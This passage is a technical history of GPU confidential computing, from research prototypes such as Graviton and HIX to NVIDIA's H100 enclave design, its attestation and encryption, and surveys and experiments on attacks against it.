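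Honeycomb still depended on a confidential VM and a trusted connection to the GPU, and the team excluded side channels. Wu, Tian and Kim also built on existing CPU enclaves in *Building GPU TEEs using CPU Secure Enclaves with GEVisor*. They criticized earlier designs for either needing modified chips or relying on untrusted software such as the driver.

StrongBox, published in 2022, is a similar design for Arm chips, the kind found in phones. It builds on TrustZone, Arm's TEE, and needs no new hardware. A phone's GPU usually shares main memory with the CPU, so a phone design cannot rely on memory sealed inside the GPU's package, as Graviton does. Wang and Oswald point out that TrustZone, unlike SGX, has no built-in way for a remote user to check what is running.

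### Prototypes without the chip

Graviton needed a new command processor, but outsiders could not reprogram the one in NVIDIA's GPUs, so Volos and colleagues emulated the new one. For each new command, the GPU interrupted the host, where software carried out the ownership checks. The customer's program also ran outside an SGX enclave. Jang and colleagues tested HIX on a virtual machine, with the hypervisor emulating the new CPU instructions and the locked PCIe routing. Telekine's prototype had no GPU enclave, and ordinary software on the server decrypted the commands that the GPU was supposed to decrypt.

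In all these prototypes, the host's own software did work that the finished design would have kept out of the host's control. Attacking them would have proved little about the finished design, because a hostile host could have changed the emulator.

The prototypes were more useful for estimating slowdowns. Volos and colleagues reported that Graviton slowed jobs by 17% to 33%. The 17% was for a small image classifier and assumed a hardware encryption engine that did not exist. Without it, training that classifier took 53% longer. They expected a real chip to run faster than the emulation, in which every ownership check had to cross the PCIe link. HIX slowed a standard set of test programs by 26% on average, but the slowdown depended heavily on how much data moved. One path-finding program ran 154% slower, while a large matrix multiplication, which spends most of its time computing, ran only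 about 6% slower.

Closed drivers and firmware also made testing harder. Both teams used open-source alternatives to NVIDIA's software, which limited the cards they could test. HIX was meant for cloud servers, but Jang and colleagues tested it on a GTX 580 with 1.5 GB of memory because their open-source driver supported that card. Hunt and colleagues chose AMD because NVIDIA officially supported only closed drivers.

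For SAGE, Ivanov and colleagues had to work out the A100's instruction format from samples, and wrote that NVIDIA's hardware documentation was "deliberately kept closed". One version of their checksum modifies its own code to block a known trick, but it reached only 75% of the GPU's peak speed. This weakened the method because an attacker could use the idle time, and the researchers could not find a practical fix without NVIDIA's help.

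Mai and colleagues could find no public specification for their AMD card, so they recorded the driver's normal start-up sequence, studied its source code, and treated the result as the correct procedure. In doing so they found five security bugs in AMD's driver, which the Linux developers fixed. But a recording of a normal driver cannot show how the card would react to a malicious one.

A chip's maker can avoid many of these problems. In 2023 Vaswani, one of Graviton's designers, and colleagues published a confidential computing design for the IPU, an AI processor made by the British company Graphcore. Gu and colleagues note that designers generally have more freedom to customise accelerators like this than commodity GPUs. However, most AI developers used NVIDIA's GPUs, which only NVIDIA could change.

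### What paper could settle

The table sorts the main attacks by whether they depend on rules anyone can read in a design or on how a particular chip behaves.

| Attack | What the design on paper could show | What needed a real chip |
|---|---|---|
| Reading or remapping GPU memory | Who may change the page tables, and what the GPU checks | Whether the firmware enforces the rules without bugs |
| Altering or replaying data on the PCIe link | Whether every message carries a counter and an integrity check | Whether all types of traffic get this protection |
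| Watching page faults | Whether the host can move GPU memory pages during a job | Whether other signals reveal the same information |
| Timing GPU work | That the host sees when each program finishes | How much those times reveal |
| Cache and transient-execution attacks | Which parts of the chip customers share | Whether anything leaks, and how fast |
| Causing faults | Whether the host can adjust voltage or clock speed | Whether this produces useful errors |

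Page faults were the easiest to deal with in theory. Graviton and HIX did not support moving GPU pages to and from main memory during a job, so the host had no page faults to watch. This prevented the attack that Xu and colleagues had used on CPU programs, but it also ruled out a feature that lets GPU programs use more data than fits on the card. A vendor that kept the feature would need another defense.

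A design that looks sound on paper can fail on real hardware. PixelVault, an earlier system, relied on the GPU's physical separation from the CPU to keep encryption keys safe. According to Volos and colleagues, later researchers showed that an attacker could attach a debugger to a running GPU program and read its registers, and that the GPU did not clear memory before reusing it. Graviton included defences against both problems, but its designers knew about them only because others had examined real GPUs.

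An emulator is of little use for the last three rows. In Graviton's prototype, handling the interrupt alone added 58 to 82 microseconds to each emulated command, which would have hidden any timing difference in the real command processor. An emulator also lacks the caches of the chip it emulates and has no circuits that could fail at low voltage. Researchers found Foreshadow and Plundervolt by experimenting on processors that Intel had already sold, and nobody could do the same with a GPU enclave until a manufacturer made one.

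## 2023: the first commercial GPU enclave, NVIDIA's H100

In July 2023 NVIDIA released an early version of the software that turned on confidential computing in the H100, a data-centre GPU it had announced the year before. Researchers could now examine a real GPU enclave instead of an emulator. In the accompanying white paper, *Confidential Compute on NVIDIA Hopper H100*, Nertney (2023) advised developers to use this version only with representative data and code. NVIDIA made the software generally available in February 2024.

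The white paper sets three goals: the host should not be able to read the customer's code and data, it should not be able to alter them, and an interposer on the PCIe link or the main memory should reveal nothing. For part of the last goal, NVIDIA relies on AMD's and Intel's processors, which encrypt the main memory.

### Ampere Protected Memory

The H100's enclave design grew out of a feature that protects films from copying. NVIDIA's GPUs could already reserve part of their memory for decrypted video frames. If a GPU unit read from that area and then tried to write anywhere else, the hardware raised a fault. Only a secure display unit could send the frames out, and only to a screen. NVIDIA's engineers asked whether a similar rule could protect ordinary computation.

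Their first solution was Ampere Protected Memory, named after Ampere, the GPU generation before the H100's Hopper. New firmware set up an enclave in GPU memory. Only SEC2, a small security processor on the GPU, could both read from the enclave and write outside it, and it encrypted whatever it wrote there. NVIDIA built a proof of concept, and Microsoft offered it to some Azure customers as a private preview.

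Ampere Protected Memory kept data secret, but it did not hide the customer's program or guarantee the integrity of the data or the program. A malicious host could not have read a hospital's patient notes in GPU memory, but it might have changed the program so that it summarized them incorrectly. Closing these gaps required new hardware, which the engineers requested late in the H100's development.

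### Why the GPU needs a confidential VM

The H100 cannot protect a job by itself, because in an ordinary VM the host could copy the data before NVIDIA's driver encrypts it, or copy the driver's keys.

Graviton left the driver with the host and had the GPU check its requests. NVIDIA instead moved the whole driver into the confidential VM and trusted it, so the customer relies on much more code.

NVIDIA's 2023 launch post, *Protecting Sensitive Data and AI Models with Confidential Computing*, specifies a CPU that can run confidential VMs. At first this mostly meant AMD's third- and fourth-generation EPYC processors. Intel's TDX was still in early access, limited to selected customers.

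The white paper required SEV-SNP on AMD processors. Its successor, *NVIDIA Secure AI with Blackwell and Hopper GPUs* (Nertney and Mandakolathur, 2025), requires only SEV and recommends SEV-SNP to protect against attacks on memory integrity. Customers should treat the recommendation as a requirement, because the SEVered attack defeated plain SEV by swapping a VM's pages.

The confidential VM also needs protection from the GPU, since the host chooses which device to attach. The CPU keeps devices out of the VM's private memory, so a counterfeit GPU gets no useful information unless the VM accepts it as genuine and starts sending it data.

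### Secure boot

The host turns on confidential mode, even though the mode protects customers from the host. A small memory chip attached to the GPU stores the setting, which takes effect at the next reset. During the reset, the GPU blocks access to its memory until its firmware has wiped that memory, so neither a new customer nor the host can read data from the previous job.

The GPU then starts its internal processors in sequence and checks the signature on each one's firmware before running it. Gu and colleagues reconstructed the sequence from NVIDIA's open-source driver and an NVIDIA engineer's forum post. The Foundation Security Processor starts first. Unchangeable code inside the GPU checks that processor's firmware, and on some boards a separate security chip checks it too. The GPU System Processor (GSP), which manages the GPU's resources, starts next, and SEC2 starts last.

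The driver includes the GSP's firmware and places it in unprotected main memory, where the hypervisor could tamper with it. The Foundation Security Processor copies the first part of the firmware into the GPU and then verifies its signature. That part loads and verifies the rest.

Secure boot stops the hypervisor from running its own firmware on the GPU. It can't detect a flaw in firmware that NVIDIA has signed, and an old version with a known flaw still carries a genuine signature. NVIDIA can revoke old firmware, and the customer can reject it during attestation.

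### Agreeing on keys through the host

The driver and the GPU now need a shared secret, but the hypervisor can read every message between them. They use a Diffie-Hellman key exchange, in which each side combines its own secret number with a public value from the other.

A toy version uses the public numbers 3 and 17. The driver picks the secret number 6, raises 3 to the 6th power, divides by 17 and sends the remainder, 15. The GPU picks the secret number 7 and sends the remainder of 3 to the 7th power, which is 11. The driver then raises 11 to the 6th power, the GPU raises 15 to the 7th, and both divide by 17 and get the remainder 8. The hypervisor sees 3, 17, 15 and 11. It could find the secret numbers here by trying every possibility, but nobody knows a way to find them in a realistic time with the sizes used in practice.

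The hypervisor carries the messages between the driver and the GPU, so with the exchange alone it could pose as the GPU and agree on a secret with the driver. The driver and GPU therefore run the exchange within a standard protocol called SPDM, which also lets the driver authenticate the GPU using a key built into the chip.

The driver and the GPU derive 44 session keys from the shared secret. Gu and colleagues list them by the part of the GPU that uses them. CUDA, in the table, is NVIDIA's software platform for running general programs on GPUs.

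| Part of the GPU | Keys | What they protect |
|---|---|---|
| GPU System Processor | 6 | Remote calls between the driver and the GPU (2), memory transfers (2), and fault reports sent to the CPU (2) |
| SEC2 security processor | 6 | Data and signed commands from CUDA programs (2), from the driver (2), and for wiping memory (2) |
| Copy engines, which move data in and out of GPU memory | 32 | Bulk transfers: 8 engines, each with separate keys for the two directions and for CUDA programs and the driver (8 × 2 × 2) |

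Separate keys for each direction stop the hypervisor from sending the driver's own message back to it as the GPU's reply. CUDA programs and the driver also use separate keys, which limits the damage if one set leaks.

The keys exist only in the VM's private memory and inside the GPU, and they disappear when the VM shuts down or the GPU resets. The GPU will not begin a second session without a full reset, which wipes its memory. A host that takes the GPU away in the middle of a job can therefore stop the work, but it gets a GPU with empty memory. NVIDIA's driver normally shuts down when no program is using the GPU. That would destroy the keys and make a full reset necessary, so customers have to run a small background program that keeps the driver loaded.

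### The firewall around registers and memory

The PCIe windows that expose an ordinary GPU's memory to the host also expose its control registers, which hold the chip's settings. In confidential mode, a hardware firewall blocks most of this access. According to NVIDIA, the GPU's firmware sets up the firewall before it enables PCIe, so the firewall is in place before the driver begins the key exchange.

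The firewall blocks the host from the whole compute protected region and hides most of the registers, leaving visible a few that the host needs to manage the card. Gu and colleagues tested this on an H100 by reading the entire 16 MB register window, four bytes at a time. In normal mode, 7.94% of the reads returned a non-zero value. In confidential mode, only 0.02% did (1,042 locations), and nearly all the others returned zero. NVIDIA has not published what those locations do, and the team asked it to explain why the host needs them.

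Two other routes into the GPU don't go through the register window. Another GPU could try to read the protected region over NVLink, NVIDIA's fast connection between GPUs, but a second firewall blocks this. An administrator could try to go through the server's remote-maintenance chip, but in confidential mode that chip gets only basic information about the card's health.

The H100 also disables its hardware debugging port and its performance counters, which record the chip's activity and could reveal something about the customer's data. Hunt and colleagues had listed disabled counters among the features a GPU would need for their Telekine defence.

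A firewall against outside access doesn't stop a program on the GPU from copying secrets into unprotected memory, so NVIDIA applied the rule from film protection. Once a compute engine has accessed the protected region, any attempt to access memory outside it causes a fault. CUDA programs can move data across the boundary only through the copy engines, whose hardware encrypts all outgoing data.

The hypervisor can thus no longer read GPU memory, change a running job through the registers, or use the GPU's own engines to copy data out.

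### How the customer checks the GPU

The host chooses the GPU, its firmware version and its mode, so the customer needs evidence of all three. Attestation provides it in the following steps.

1. Software acting for the customer creates a random number of at least 128 bits and sends it to the GPU. The GPU includes the number in its report, so the host can't answer with an old report from a time when the GPU was in a better state.
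2. The GPU signs the report with an attestation key. It derives this key at each full reset from a secret in the chip and the fingerprints of its firmware.
3. The verifier follows a chain of five certificates from the attestation key to NVIDIA's root certificate. The driver supplies some of these, so the verifier uses its own copy of the root certificate in case the driver is compromised. It also asks an online NVIDIA service whether anyone has revoked a certificate.
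4. The verifier compares the measurements in the report with reference files that NVIDIA publishes for each release. The driver and the card's start-up firmware have separate files.
5. If everything matches, the customer marks the GPU as ready, and the driver begins accepting CUDA programs.

The identity key behind this chain is unique to each H100. Nertney writes that NVIDIA keeps the public half and, during manufacturing, destroys every copy of the private half except the one in the chip. Customers cannot confirm this.

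A report has room for 64 measurements, far too few to cover the whole chip. NVIDIA's engineers considered measuring every register and all the memory, but found it impractical because of the volume and the difficulty of preparing reference values. Instead, they measured a set of important registers and included a check that the GPU had completed its confidential set-up. A passing report is therefore good evidence about the firmware and the main settings, but it doesn't rule out every other change.

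The verifier can run inside the confidential VM or as a remote service operated by NVIDIA. The local verifier suits sites without an internet connection, but its list of revoked certificates may be out of date. The remote service checks the report and returns a signed result, but the customer has to trust the service. In either case the customer should check the CPU's report first, because if the host had altered the software in the VM, that software could approve any GPU.

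Skipping attestation is particularly risky because of the H100's developer mode, which keeps encryption on but re-enables the performance counters so that programmers can find out why their code is slow. NVIDIA (2024) lists as a known issue in its release notes that a GPU in developer mode marks itself as ready. A host could start the GPU in this mode, and a customer who never requested an attestation report would see the job run normally. The report identifies the mode, which makes the check fail.

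### Encrypted transfer through the staging buffer

After verifying the GPU, the customer can load the model through the staging buffer, which NVIDIA calls a bounce buffer. The GPU's copy engines check and decrypt incoming data and encrypt outgoing results.

The encryption method is AES-GCM with 256-bit keys. It takes the key, the plaintext and a 96-bit initialisation vector that changes with every message, and produces the ciphertext and a short tag that depends on all three inputs. If anyone changes the ciphertext, the receiver calculates a different tag and rejects the message.

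The changing number stops the host from learning anything by comparing ciphertexts, as the write counter does in the toy cipher for CPU enclaves. It also stops the host from replaying old messages, because the sender and receiver each keep their own count and the receiver ignores any number supplied with the message.

Suppose the hospital's VM sends a drug dose of 40 mg as message 7 and a correction to 10 mg as message 8. The host saves message 7 and delivers it again in place of message 8. The GPU calculates the tag for message number 8, so the tags don't match and the transfer fails. The same check catches messages that the host drops or delivers out of order. Several streams of data can share one copy engine and its keys, so each stream has a separate message count in each direction.

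AES-GCM becomes unsafe if two different messages use the same key and counter value, so the key needs replacing before the counter runs out. According to NVIDIA's release notes, an application will crash when that happens. A full 96-bit counter would last more than two trillion years at a billion messages a second, so presumably some of the bits are fixed and only the rest count messages.

The white paper described automatic key replacement as a feature of NVIDIA's software, but the first general release lacked it. According to NVIDIA's 2024 release notes, an attacker who recorded enough traffic might try to break the encryption or the key, and customers could get new keys only by restarting the VM. By August 2025, NVIDIA (2025) listed the feature as missing from the newer Blackwell GPUs and from the H100's multi-GPU mode.

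The driver also encrypts or signs commands, GPU programs and other control data before they reach the buffer. It had to protect traffic from NVIDIA's unified memory, which Graviton and HIX had avoided. Unified memory moves pages between the CPU and the GPU automatically, and Gu and colleagues found that the GPU records the resulting page faults inside the protected region and sends encrypted reports to the driver.

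The hypervisor can't read the data or alter it undetected, but it can still measure how much passes through the buffer and when. Researchers later found that some control information in the buffer was unprotected.

Encrypted traffic between the CPU and GPU accounts for most of the slowdown in confidential mode. NVIDIA put the transfer speed at roughly 4 GB per second, limited by how fast the CPU can encrypt. Yang, Sonji and Jog, in *Dissecting Performance Overheads of Confidential Computing on GPU-based Systems*, measured about 3 GB per second on an Intel server. At 4 GB per second, loading a 40 GB model takes ten seconds, but the weights then stay on the GPU and the calculations run at full speed.

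A language model receives and returns little data relative to the computation it does. Zhu, Yin and colleagues (2024), in *Confidential Computing on NVIDIA Hopper GPUs*, ran Llama 3.1 models on an H100. The 8-billion-parameter version produced 6.9% fewer tokens (pieces of text) per second in confidential mode, and its first token took 29 milliseconds instead of 24. They measured no slowdown for the 70-billion-parameter version. Yang and colleagues found that programs using unified memory slow down drastically, because every page that moves needs encrypting.

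### What is encrypted, and what is not

According to NVIDIA's own documents, the H100 lacks the CPU-style memory encryption engine that some early commentary expected. Nertney writes that the GPU runs "unencrypted code on unencrypted data" in its memory, and that this memory "is not encrypted". The table follows the hospital's data through the system.

| Where the data are | Encrypted? | What keeps the host out |
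|---|---|---|
| VM's private memory, on modules in the server | Yes, by the CPU | Encryption and the CPU's checks on who owns each page |
| Staging buffer and PCIe link | Yes, by software in the VM or by the GPU | Encryption, tags and message counters |
| GPU's compute protected region | No | The firewall and the sealed package |
| NVLink between H100s, in multi-GPU mode | No | Giving all the GPUs and the switches between them to one VM |

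The first and third rows differ because of where the memory is. A server's main memory is on removable modules, where an attacker can fit an interposer, so CPU makers treat everything outside the processor as exposed. Neither Intel's nor AMD's encryption for confidential VMs uses counters or guarantees freshness by itself.

The H100's memory chips are stacked beside the processor in the same package and connected to it by microscopic wiring. Yang and colleagues explain the assumption that an attacker is unlikely to intercept or change data on wiring that small. NVIDIA makes the slightly narrower claim that the memory is secure against common physical attack tools such as interposers.

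NVIDIA's other products suggest that packaging determined whether a GPU encrypted its memory traffic. The later RTX PRO 6000 Blackwell Server Edition has memory chips outside the processor's package, and in confidential mode it encrypts the data travelling to and from them.

The firewall rules out ciphertext attacks like CIPHERLEAKS on the protected region, because the host can't read that memory in any form. But the memory is in plaintext, so the GPU has no second layer of protection. On a CPU, a host that gets past the ownership checks may still find only encrypted data. A flaw in the H100's firewall could expose the hospital's notes and the model's weights directly.

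The H100 also has an unprotected region of memory, which any device can read and write. The driver and the GPU can use it for data that are already encrypted.

### Protected PCIe: eight GPUs without encryption between them

The first general release allowed only one GPU per confidential VM. The original H100 has 80 GB of memory, which is too little for the largest language models, and training usually needs many GPUs working together.

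The 2023 white paper described a plan in which a copy engine would encrypt data bound for another GPU and place the encrypted copy in the unprotected part of GPU memory. The second GPU would fetch that copy and decrypt it into its own protected region. According to the white paper, this would slow the connection. On the H100, the copy engines do the extra work.

In 2025 NVIDIA released a different solution, Protected PCIe, for servers with eight H100s, or the similar H200s, and four NVSwitch chips that connect them. One confidential VM gets all twelve chips. Traffic between the CPU and the GPUs still goes through the staging buffer encrypted, but traffic between the GPUs is in plaintext. NVIDIA says it changed the security model to treat data on NVLink as trusted for performance reasons. The customer can attest the switches as well as the GPUs.

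Protected PCIe leaves a hostile hypervisor no obvious software route to the plaintext, because the hypervisor has handed every GPU and switch on the NVLink network to a single customer. The drawback is that a customer has to take the whole server, even for a job that needs only two GPUs.

Someone who can open the server is in a stronger position than an intruder who controls only the hypervisor. In *Security issues in Protected PCIe mode*, a thread on NVIDIA's developer forum, a user asked whether a physical attack could expose the data on NVLink. The reply confirmed that it could, but noted that NVLink is proprietary, so an attacker might struggle to obtain equipment that can record and decode its signals. A government that owned the servers would have physical access and might be able to build that equipment. NVIDIA's Blackwell GPUs, the generation after Hopper, also encrypt NVLink traffic.

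## 2024: which attacks were expected to carry over to GPUs

With the H100 on the market, researchers could ask which known attacks would work on a real product. In August 2024 Wang and Oswald posted the first version of their survey. They reviewed published attacks on ordinary GPUs and on CPU enclaves and forecast which ones might carry over to GPU enclaves. Oswald had worked on VoltPillager and PMFault, two voltage attacks on Intel processors.

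Wang and Oswald wrote that the H100's confidential mode was open only to select users, that NVIDIA's libraries were unfinished, and that nobody could yet test the attacks. Their account was already out of date. NVIDIA had released the software in February, and McDowell's *NVIDIA H100 Confidential Computing* (2024) dates the announcement of general access to the end of April. A month after the survey appeared, Zhu and colleagues published their speed tests of Llama models on an H100. The forecasts, however, were based on NVIDIA's white paper and attacks on other hardware.

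Most of the GPU attacks in the survey assumed an ordinary user whose program shares the GPU with the victim's. A hostile hypervisor has far more power over the server but may have no program on the GPU at all. NVIDIA's general release covered only a whole GPU assigned to a single VM, so the victim shared it with no other VM. Several of the surveyed attacks also used performance counters, which confidential mode turns off. The attacks on CPU enclaves are better evidence of the threat from a hostile hypervisor because they used the host's own powers.

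### Flaws inherited from the confidential VM

The most direct forecast for the H100 was that an attacker would attack it through the CPU. Wang and Oswald pointed to WeSee and CacheWarp, two attacks on AMD's SEV-SNP that let a hostile hypervisor tamper with a running VM. WeSee lets the attacker write to the VM's memory, so they expected that it could be used to change commands and data on their way to the GPU. CacheWarp worried them more because it does not depend on which software the VM runs. They knew of few attacks on confidential VMs, perhaps because the technology was new, and urged researchers to examine Intel's TDX as well.

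They made a similar forecast for the research prototypes that keep part of the GPU driver in an SGX enclave. A host that watches page faults might extract a key from the enclave's cryptography library and then read everything the enclave sends to the GPU. Even without a key, the host might learn something about the job from the enclave's memory accesses, such as how many objects a video-analysis network found in each frame.

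The inheritance argument follows from NVIDIA's published design. The confidential VM holds the session keys, and the driver inside it issues the GPU's commands. The GPU checks that each message has a valid tag and the right message number, but these checks don't distinguish the customer from an intruder inside the VM. An attacker who controls the VM can therefore do anything the customer can, including replacing the model or copying its weights out of the GPU. The hospital's patient notes are even easier to reach because they are in plaintext in the VM before the GPU receives them.

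Attesting the GPU would not reveal the attack, because the GPU is genuine and its firmware is intact. The CPU's report may not reveal it either, because the VM's memory is measured before boot and the measurement cannot show later tampering.

How much the attacker gains depends on the flaw. A leaked session key exposes only the traffic it protects. A flaw that lets the attacker write to the VM's memory is more serious because it can lead to control of the driver. A flaw that only reveals which pages the VM uses might give the host little information about the GPU's work.

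The argument still depends on the CPU attack working against the customer's VM, with its particular processor, updates and software. Wang and Oswald cited no experiment that tried WeSee or CacheWarp with an H100 attached.

### Separating CPU flaws from GPU flaws

A successful attack on the confidential VM would not show that the GPU has the same flaw. WeSee exploits how a VM on an AMD processor handles a particular event signal, and the H100 does not use that mechanism to protect its memory. The H100's firewall rules out a GPU version of CIPHERLEAKS.

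Whether a flaw is in the CPU or the GPU affects who can fix it and who is exposed. If AMD repairs a flaw in SEV-SNP, GPU jobs on updated servers regain protection without any change to the GPU. Customers could also move to an Intel server with the same model of GPU. A flaw in the H100's firewall would affect customers on both kinds of server, and they would have to wait for NVIDIA to fix it.

*SoK* (Wang, Huang and colleagues, 2026) reviewed 51 designs for protecting accelerators and found that 42 rely on a CPU TEE, and so can inherit its weaknesses. It places the H100 among the designs whose security controls are on the accelerator itself, separated from the CPU by hardware. This supports treating CPU and GPU flaws separately, even though the customer needs both chips to be secure.

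Wang and colleagues also argue that an accelerator does not strictly need a CPU TEE. A driver can allocate memory and schedule work without reading the data, so a design can encrypt sensitive data and leave the driver on the host. Graviton did this, although it still used an SGX enclave for the customer's own program.

### Voltage and frequency faults

GPUs raise and lower their voltage and clock speed to save power. Wang and Oswald expected attackers to try to cause errors by manipulating these settings, as Plundervolt had on CPUs. Two experiments on GPUs without an enclave supported this expectation. In 2020, Sabbagh and colleagues pushed an AMD GPU outside its normal voltage and frequency range and recovered an AES key in 15 minutes. In 2023, Sun and colleagues published Lightning, which changed an NVIDIA GPU's voltage through its driver and reduced the accuracy of image-recognition networks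 by 69.1% on average.

Neural networks are harder targets than encryption because their later layers usually absorb random errors. Sun and colleagues had to search for the most sensitive parts of a network and tune the timing of each fault. An attacker who wanted one particular wrong answer, such as a changed diagnosis, would presumably need even more precision.

Wang and Oswald described two ways to attack the H100 by changing its voltage. In the first, an attacker who has already taken over the confidential VM does this through NVIDIA's driver. This seems to add little, because that attacker could change the model or its answers directly. In the second, an attacker with physical access to the server sends false messages to the GPU's voltage regulator, as VoltPillager did with a CPU. This attack doesn't depend on a flaw in the VM.

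The white paper gave few details about how the H100 manages its voltage, so the survey left open whether either route would produce errors an attacker could use. NVIDIA lists "fault injection countermeasures" among the features it added in the two GPU generations before the H100. Wang and Oswald suggested that GPU makers could also copy Intel's fix for Plundervolt.

### Cache leakage between linked GPUs

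In 2023 Dutta and colleagues showed that a program on one GPU could spy on a program on another in a DGX-1, an NVIDIA server with eight P100 GPUs connected by NVLink. The spying program monitored the other GPU's cache, as cache attacks on CPUs do, and could infer the number of neurons in the victim's neural network. Two cooperating programs could also use the cache to pass messages at 4 MB per second.

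Wang and Oswald named two obstacles to the attack on the H100. The spying program needs access to the other GPU's memory over NVLink, and NVIDIA's protections may block that access. The H100 also has a 50 MB cache, compared with 4 MB on the P100, so the program has much more cache to fill and monitor.

The forecast concerned a single customer using several GPUs, a setup the 2024 release did not yet support. To spy on that customer, an attacker would need to get inside the customer's own job, and would then probably have better ways to steal data. The leak would matter more if the linked GPUs belonged to different customers.

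### Leakage between partitions of one GPU

NVIDIA's Multi-Instance GPU feature (MIG) divides one GPU into several smaller ones, each with its own share of the memory and cache. The white paper described using MIG to give several customers protected parts of one H100. A hostile host could then choose which customers share the victim's GPU.

Zhang and colleagues found in 2023 that MIG partitions still shared the last level of the translation lookaside buffer (TLB), a small memory where the GPU keeps recently used address translations. They used it to pass messages between partitions at about 31 KB per second and to identify which machine-learning software a neighbour was running. Passing messages requires a cooperating program on the victim's side, so it is less dangerous than spying on a neighbour that isn't cooperating.

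The researchers had examined the A100 and H100, so their evidence was closer to the product than that from the NVLink experiment on P100s. But they had worked out the TLB's structure partly by reading and changing GPU memory through a PCIe window, which the firewall closes in confidential mode. That would make the study harder to repeat, but would not by itself stop partitions from sharing the TLB. Wang and Oswald left open whether other parts of the chip, such as the first-level caches and the command processor, were separate between partitions.

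### Leftover data and physical access to memory

The survey's last two forecasts were about the research prototypes. Early GPUs often did not clear memory before giving it to another program. In 2014 Lee and colleagues used the leftover data to identify which web pages a user had visited, with 95.4% accuracy and without special privileges. Manufacturers have since fixed many of these flaws, which only requires wiping memory before reusing it.

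Wang and Oswald wrote that GPU enclave designs often overlook wiping memory before it is reused. That was too broad, since Graviton wiped every page before it changed owner. They also mentioned cold boot attacks, in which an attacker cools the memory chips so that their contents survive a reset. The H100 wipes its memory during a reset, before it allows access again.

The prototypes left GPU memory in plaintext, so anyone who could reach the memory chips could read the data. Wang and Oswald thought the H100 most likely had an encryption engine like SGX's and marked it as encrypting its memory in their comparison of designs, although they noted that the details were unclear. NVIDIA engineers Dhanuskodi, Guha and colleagues had already written in *Creating the First Confidential GPUs* (January 2024) that the memory was not encrypted, so the survey's concern about prototypes applied to the H100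 too.

Some physical attacks measure a GPU's power use, which encrypting its memory would not necessarily hide. In 2022 Maia and colleagues worked out the structure of 64 neural networks from the magnetic field around a GPU's power cable. The attack did not recover the networks' weights, so it would matter little for a model whose structure is already public.

The table sets out the six forecasts and the evidence available in 2024.

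| Expected attack | Main target of the forecast | Reasoning | Obstacle or open question | Evidence in 2024 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Flaws inherited from the confidential VM | H100 | The VM holds the keys and directs the GPU | Whether the CPU attack works on the customer's VM | Attacks on SEV-SNP without a GPU |
| Voltage and frequency faults | Prototypes and H100 | Software or hardware can change the GPU's voltage | Unknown protections, and networks tolerate random errors | Faults on ordinary AMD and NVIDIA GPUs |
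| Cache leakage between linked GPUs | H100 | One GPU can disturb another's cache over NVLink | Limits on access to other GPUs, and a larger cache | Spying between P100s |
| Leakage between partitions | H100 | Partitions share some hardware | Which parts remain shared in confidential mode | A shared TLB on the A100 and H100 |
| Leftover data | Prototypes | Some designs do not clear memory | Clearing memory removes the data | Attacks on older GPUs |
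| Physical access to memory | Prototypes | GPU memory is in plaintext | The memory may be inside a sealed package | The designs' own assumptions |

### The lack of independent tests

Reuel, Bucknall and colleagues (2024) wrote of GPU enclaves in *Open Problems in Technical AI Governance* that it was "as-yet unknown how secure such systems are in practice" because independent testing was lacking. They noted that outside tests of CPU enclaves had found many potential vulnerabilities, and called for similar work on GPU enclaves and the GPU System Processor.

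Past flaws in CPU enclaves are a good reason to expect some in GPUs, but they are little help in predicting which ones. The inheritance argument is stronger than most of the other forecasts because it relies on the GPU's known dependence on the CPU, while they rely on an unproven similarity between the H100 and earlier hardware.

Testing was also hard to arrange. *Confidential LLM Inference* (2025) still listed only Microsoft Azure and Google Cloud as offering confidential H100s for production use. Renting one does not give a researcher control of the hypervisor, so testing a hostile host requires access to a whole server with an H100 and one of the few supported CPUs. NVIDIA's 2024 announcement listed two generations of AMD's EPYC and one of Intel's Xeon as supported.

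Reuel and colleagues also had doubts about using GPU enclaves to verify promises about AI training. They questioned whether attestation could reliably identify a particular chip or the data it was processing, and noted that most implementations did not cover many accelerators working together. Packaging that reveals or responds to tampering could help against an owner who opens the hardware, but it has to allow for the heavy cooling and fast connections that AI chips need, and they found little evidence of how well it works in practice.

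## 2025 to 2026: what outside researchers found in the H100's protections

To act as a hostile host, a researcher needs a confidential H100 and control of the hypervisor. A team at IBM Research and Ohio State University had both, and published its results in July 2025 as *NVIDIA GPU Confidential Computing Demystified* (Gu, Stephen and colleagues, 2025). The team presented a revised version, *Blueprint, Bootstrap, and Bridge*, at the MLSys machine-learning conference in 2026. It kept the same experiments but judged some of the results more severely.

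The commands and bulk data that the team could observe were protected, but related information often was not. A host could see queue positions, completion signals and some timing. None of the experiments recovered a customer's data, model weights or keys.

### The test machine and the method

The team studied H100s in a server where four NVSwitch chips connect the GPUs, although NVIDIA's software at the time let a confidential VM use only one GPU. They relied mainly on NVIDIA's open-source kernel driver, including the part that handles unified memory.

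They modified this code to log the driver's commands, transfers and key use, and decoded the log with 1,588 command types taken from NVIDIA's software development kit. They also read the shared memory from the hypervisor, as a hostile host would, so they could compare what the driver sent with what the host could see.

The method follows a message only until the GPU picks it up, so it would not detect a mistake in how the GPU's firmware handles the message afterwards. The findings cover only one GPU model and the driver versions the team examined.

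### Four million register reads

Gu and colleagues scanned the H100's control registers, making about 4.2 million reads in each mode. The full results also include error codes.

| Result of the read | Normal mode | Confidential mode |
|---|---|---|
| A value other than zero | 7.94% | 0.02% (1,042 fields) |
| Zero | 11.81% | 99.78% |
| An error code | 80.25% | 0.19% |

The zeros give an attacker very little, because a protected register and an address with nothing behind it look the same.

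The 1,042 remaining fields are harder to judge because NVIDIA does not publish specifications for its control registers, and its open-source driver and administration tool refer to only a few of them. A field could hold a harmless version number or a counter that changes with the customer's work, and the scan doesn't show which. The scan also only read the registers, so it doesn't show whether the host can write to any of them.

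### Six routes through shared memory

The VM and the GPU exchange almost everything else through the staging buffer, which the host can read and write. The team found six routes.

| Route | What the host can observe | Possible manipulation | Proposed remedy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Commands to the GPU System Processor (GSP) | Queue positions and message headers | Reordering, repeating or dropping commands | Encrypt the queue information too |
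| Small transfers through the GSP | Possibly the size of a transfer, from its timing | None found | Constant-time handling or random noise |
| Memory fault reports | A pointer that moves with each new fault | None found | None, because the risk is low |
| Unified memory | Queue information and completion signals of the set-up channel | Pointing the GPU at other commands, which signature checks should block | Encrypt these fields |
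| Memory wiping | Wipe commands and completion signals | False completion signals | Stronger protection for the channel |
| CUDA programs | Unknown | Unknown | A list of what needs encrypting |

The third column describes what the exposed fields might allow. The team did not report carrying out any of these manipulations.

### Commands to the GPU System Processor

The driver manages the GPU by sending commands to the GSP and reading its replies. Both are encrypted and carry integrity tags as they pass through a queue in the staging buffer, so the receiver would reject a message if the host had altered its contents.

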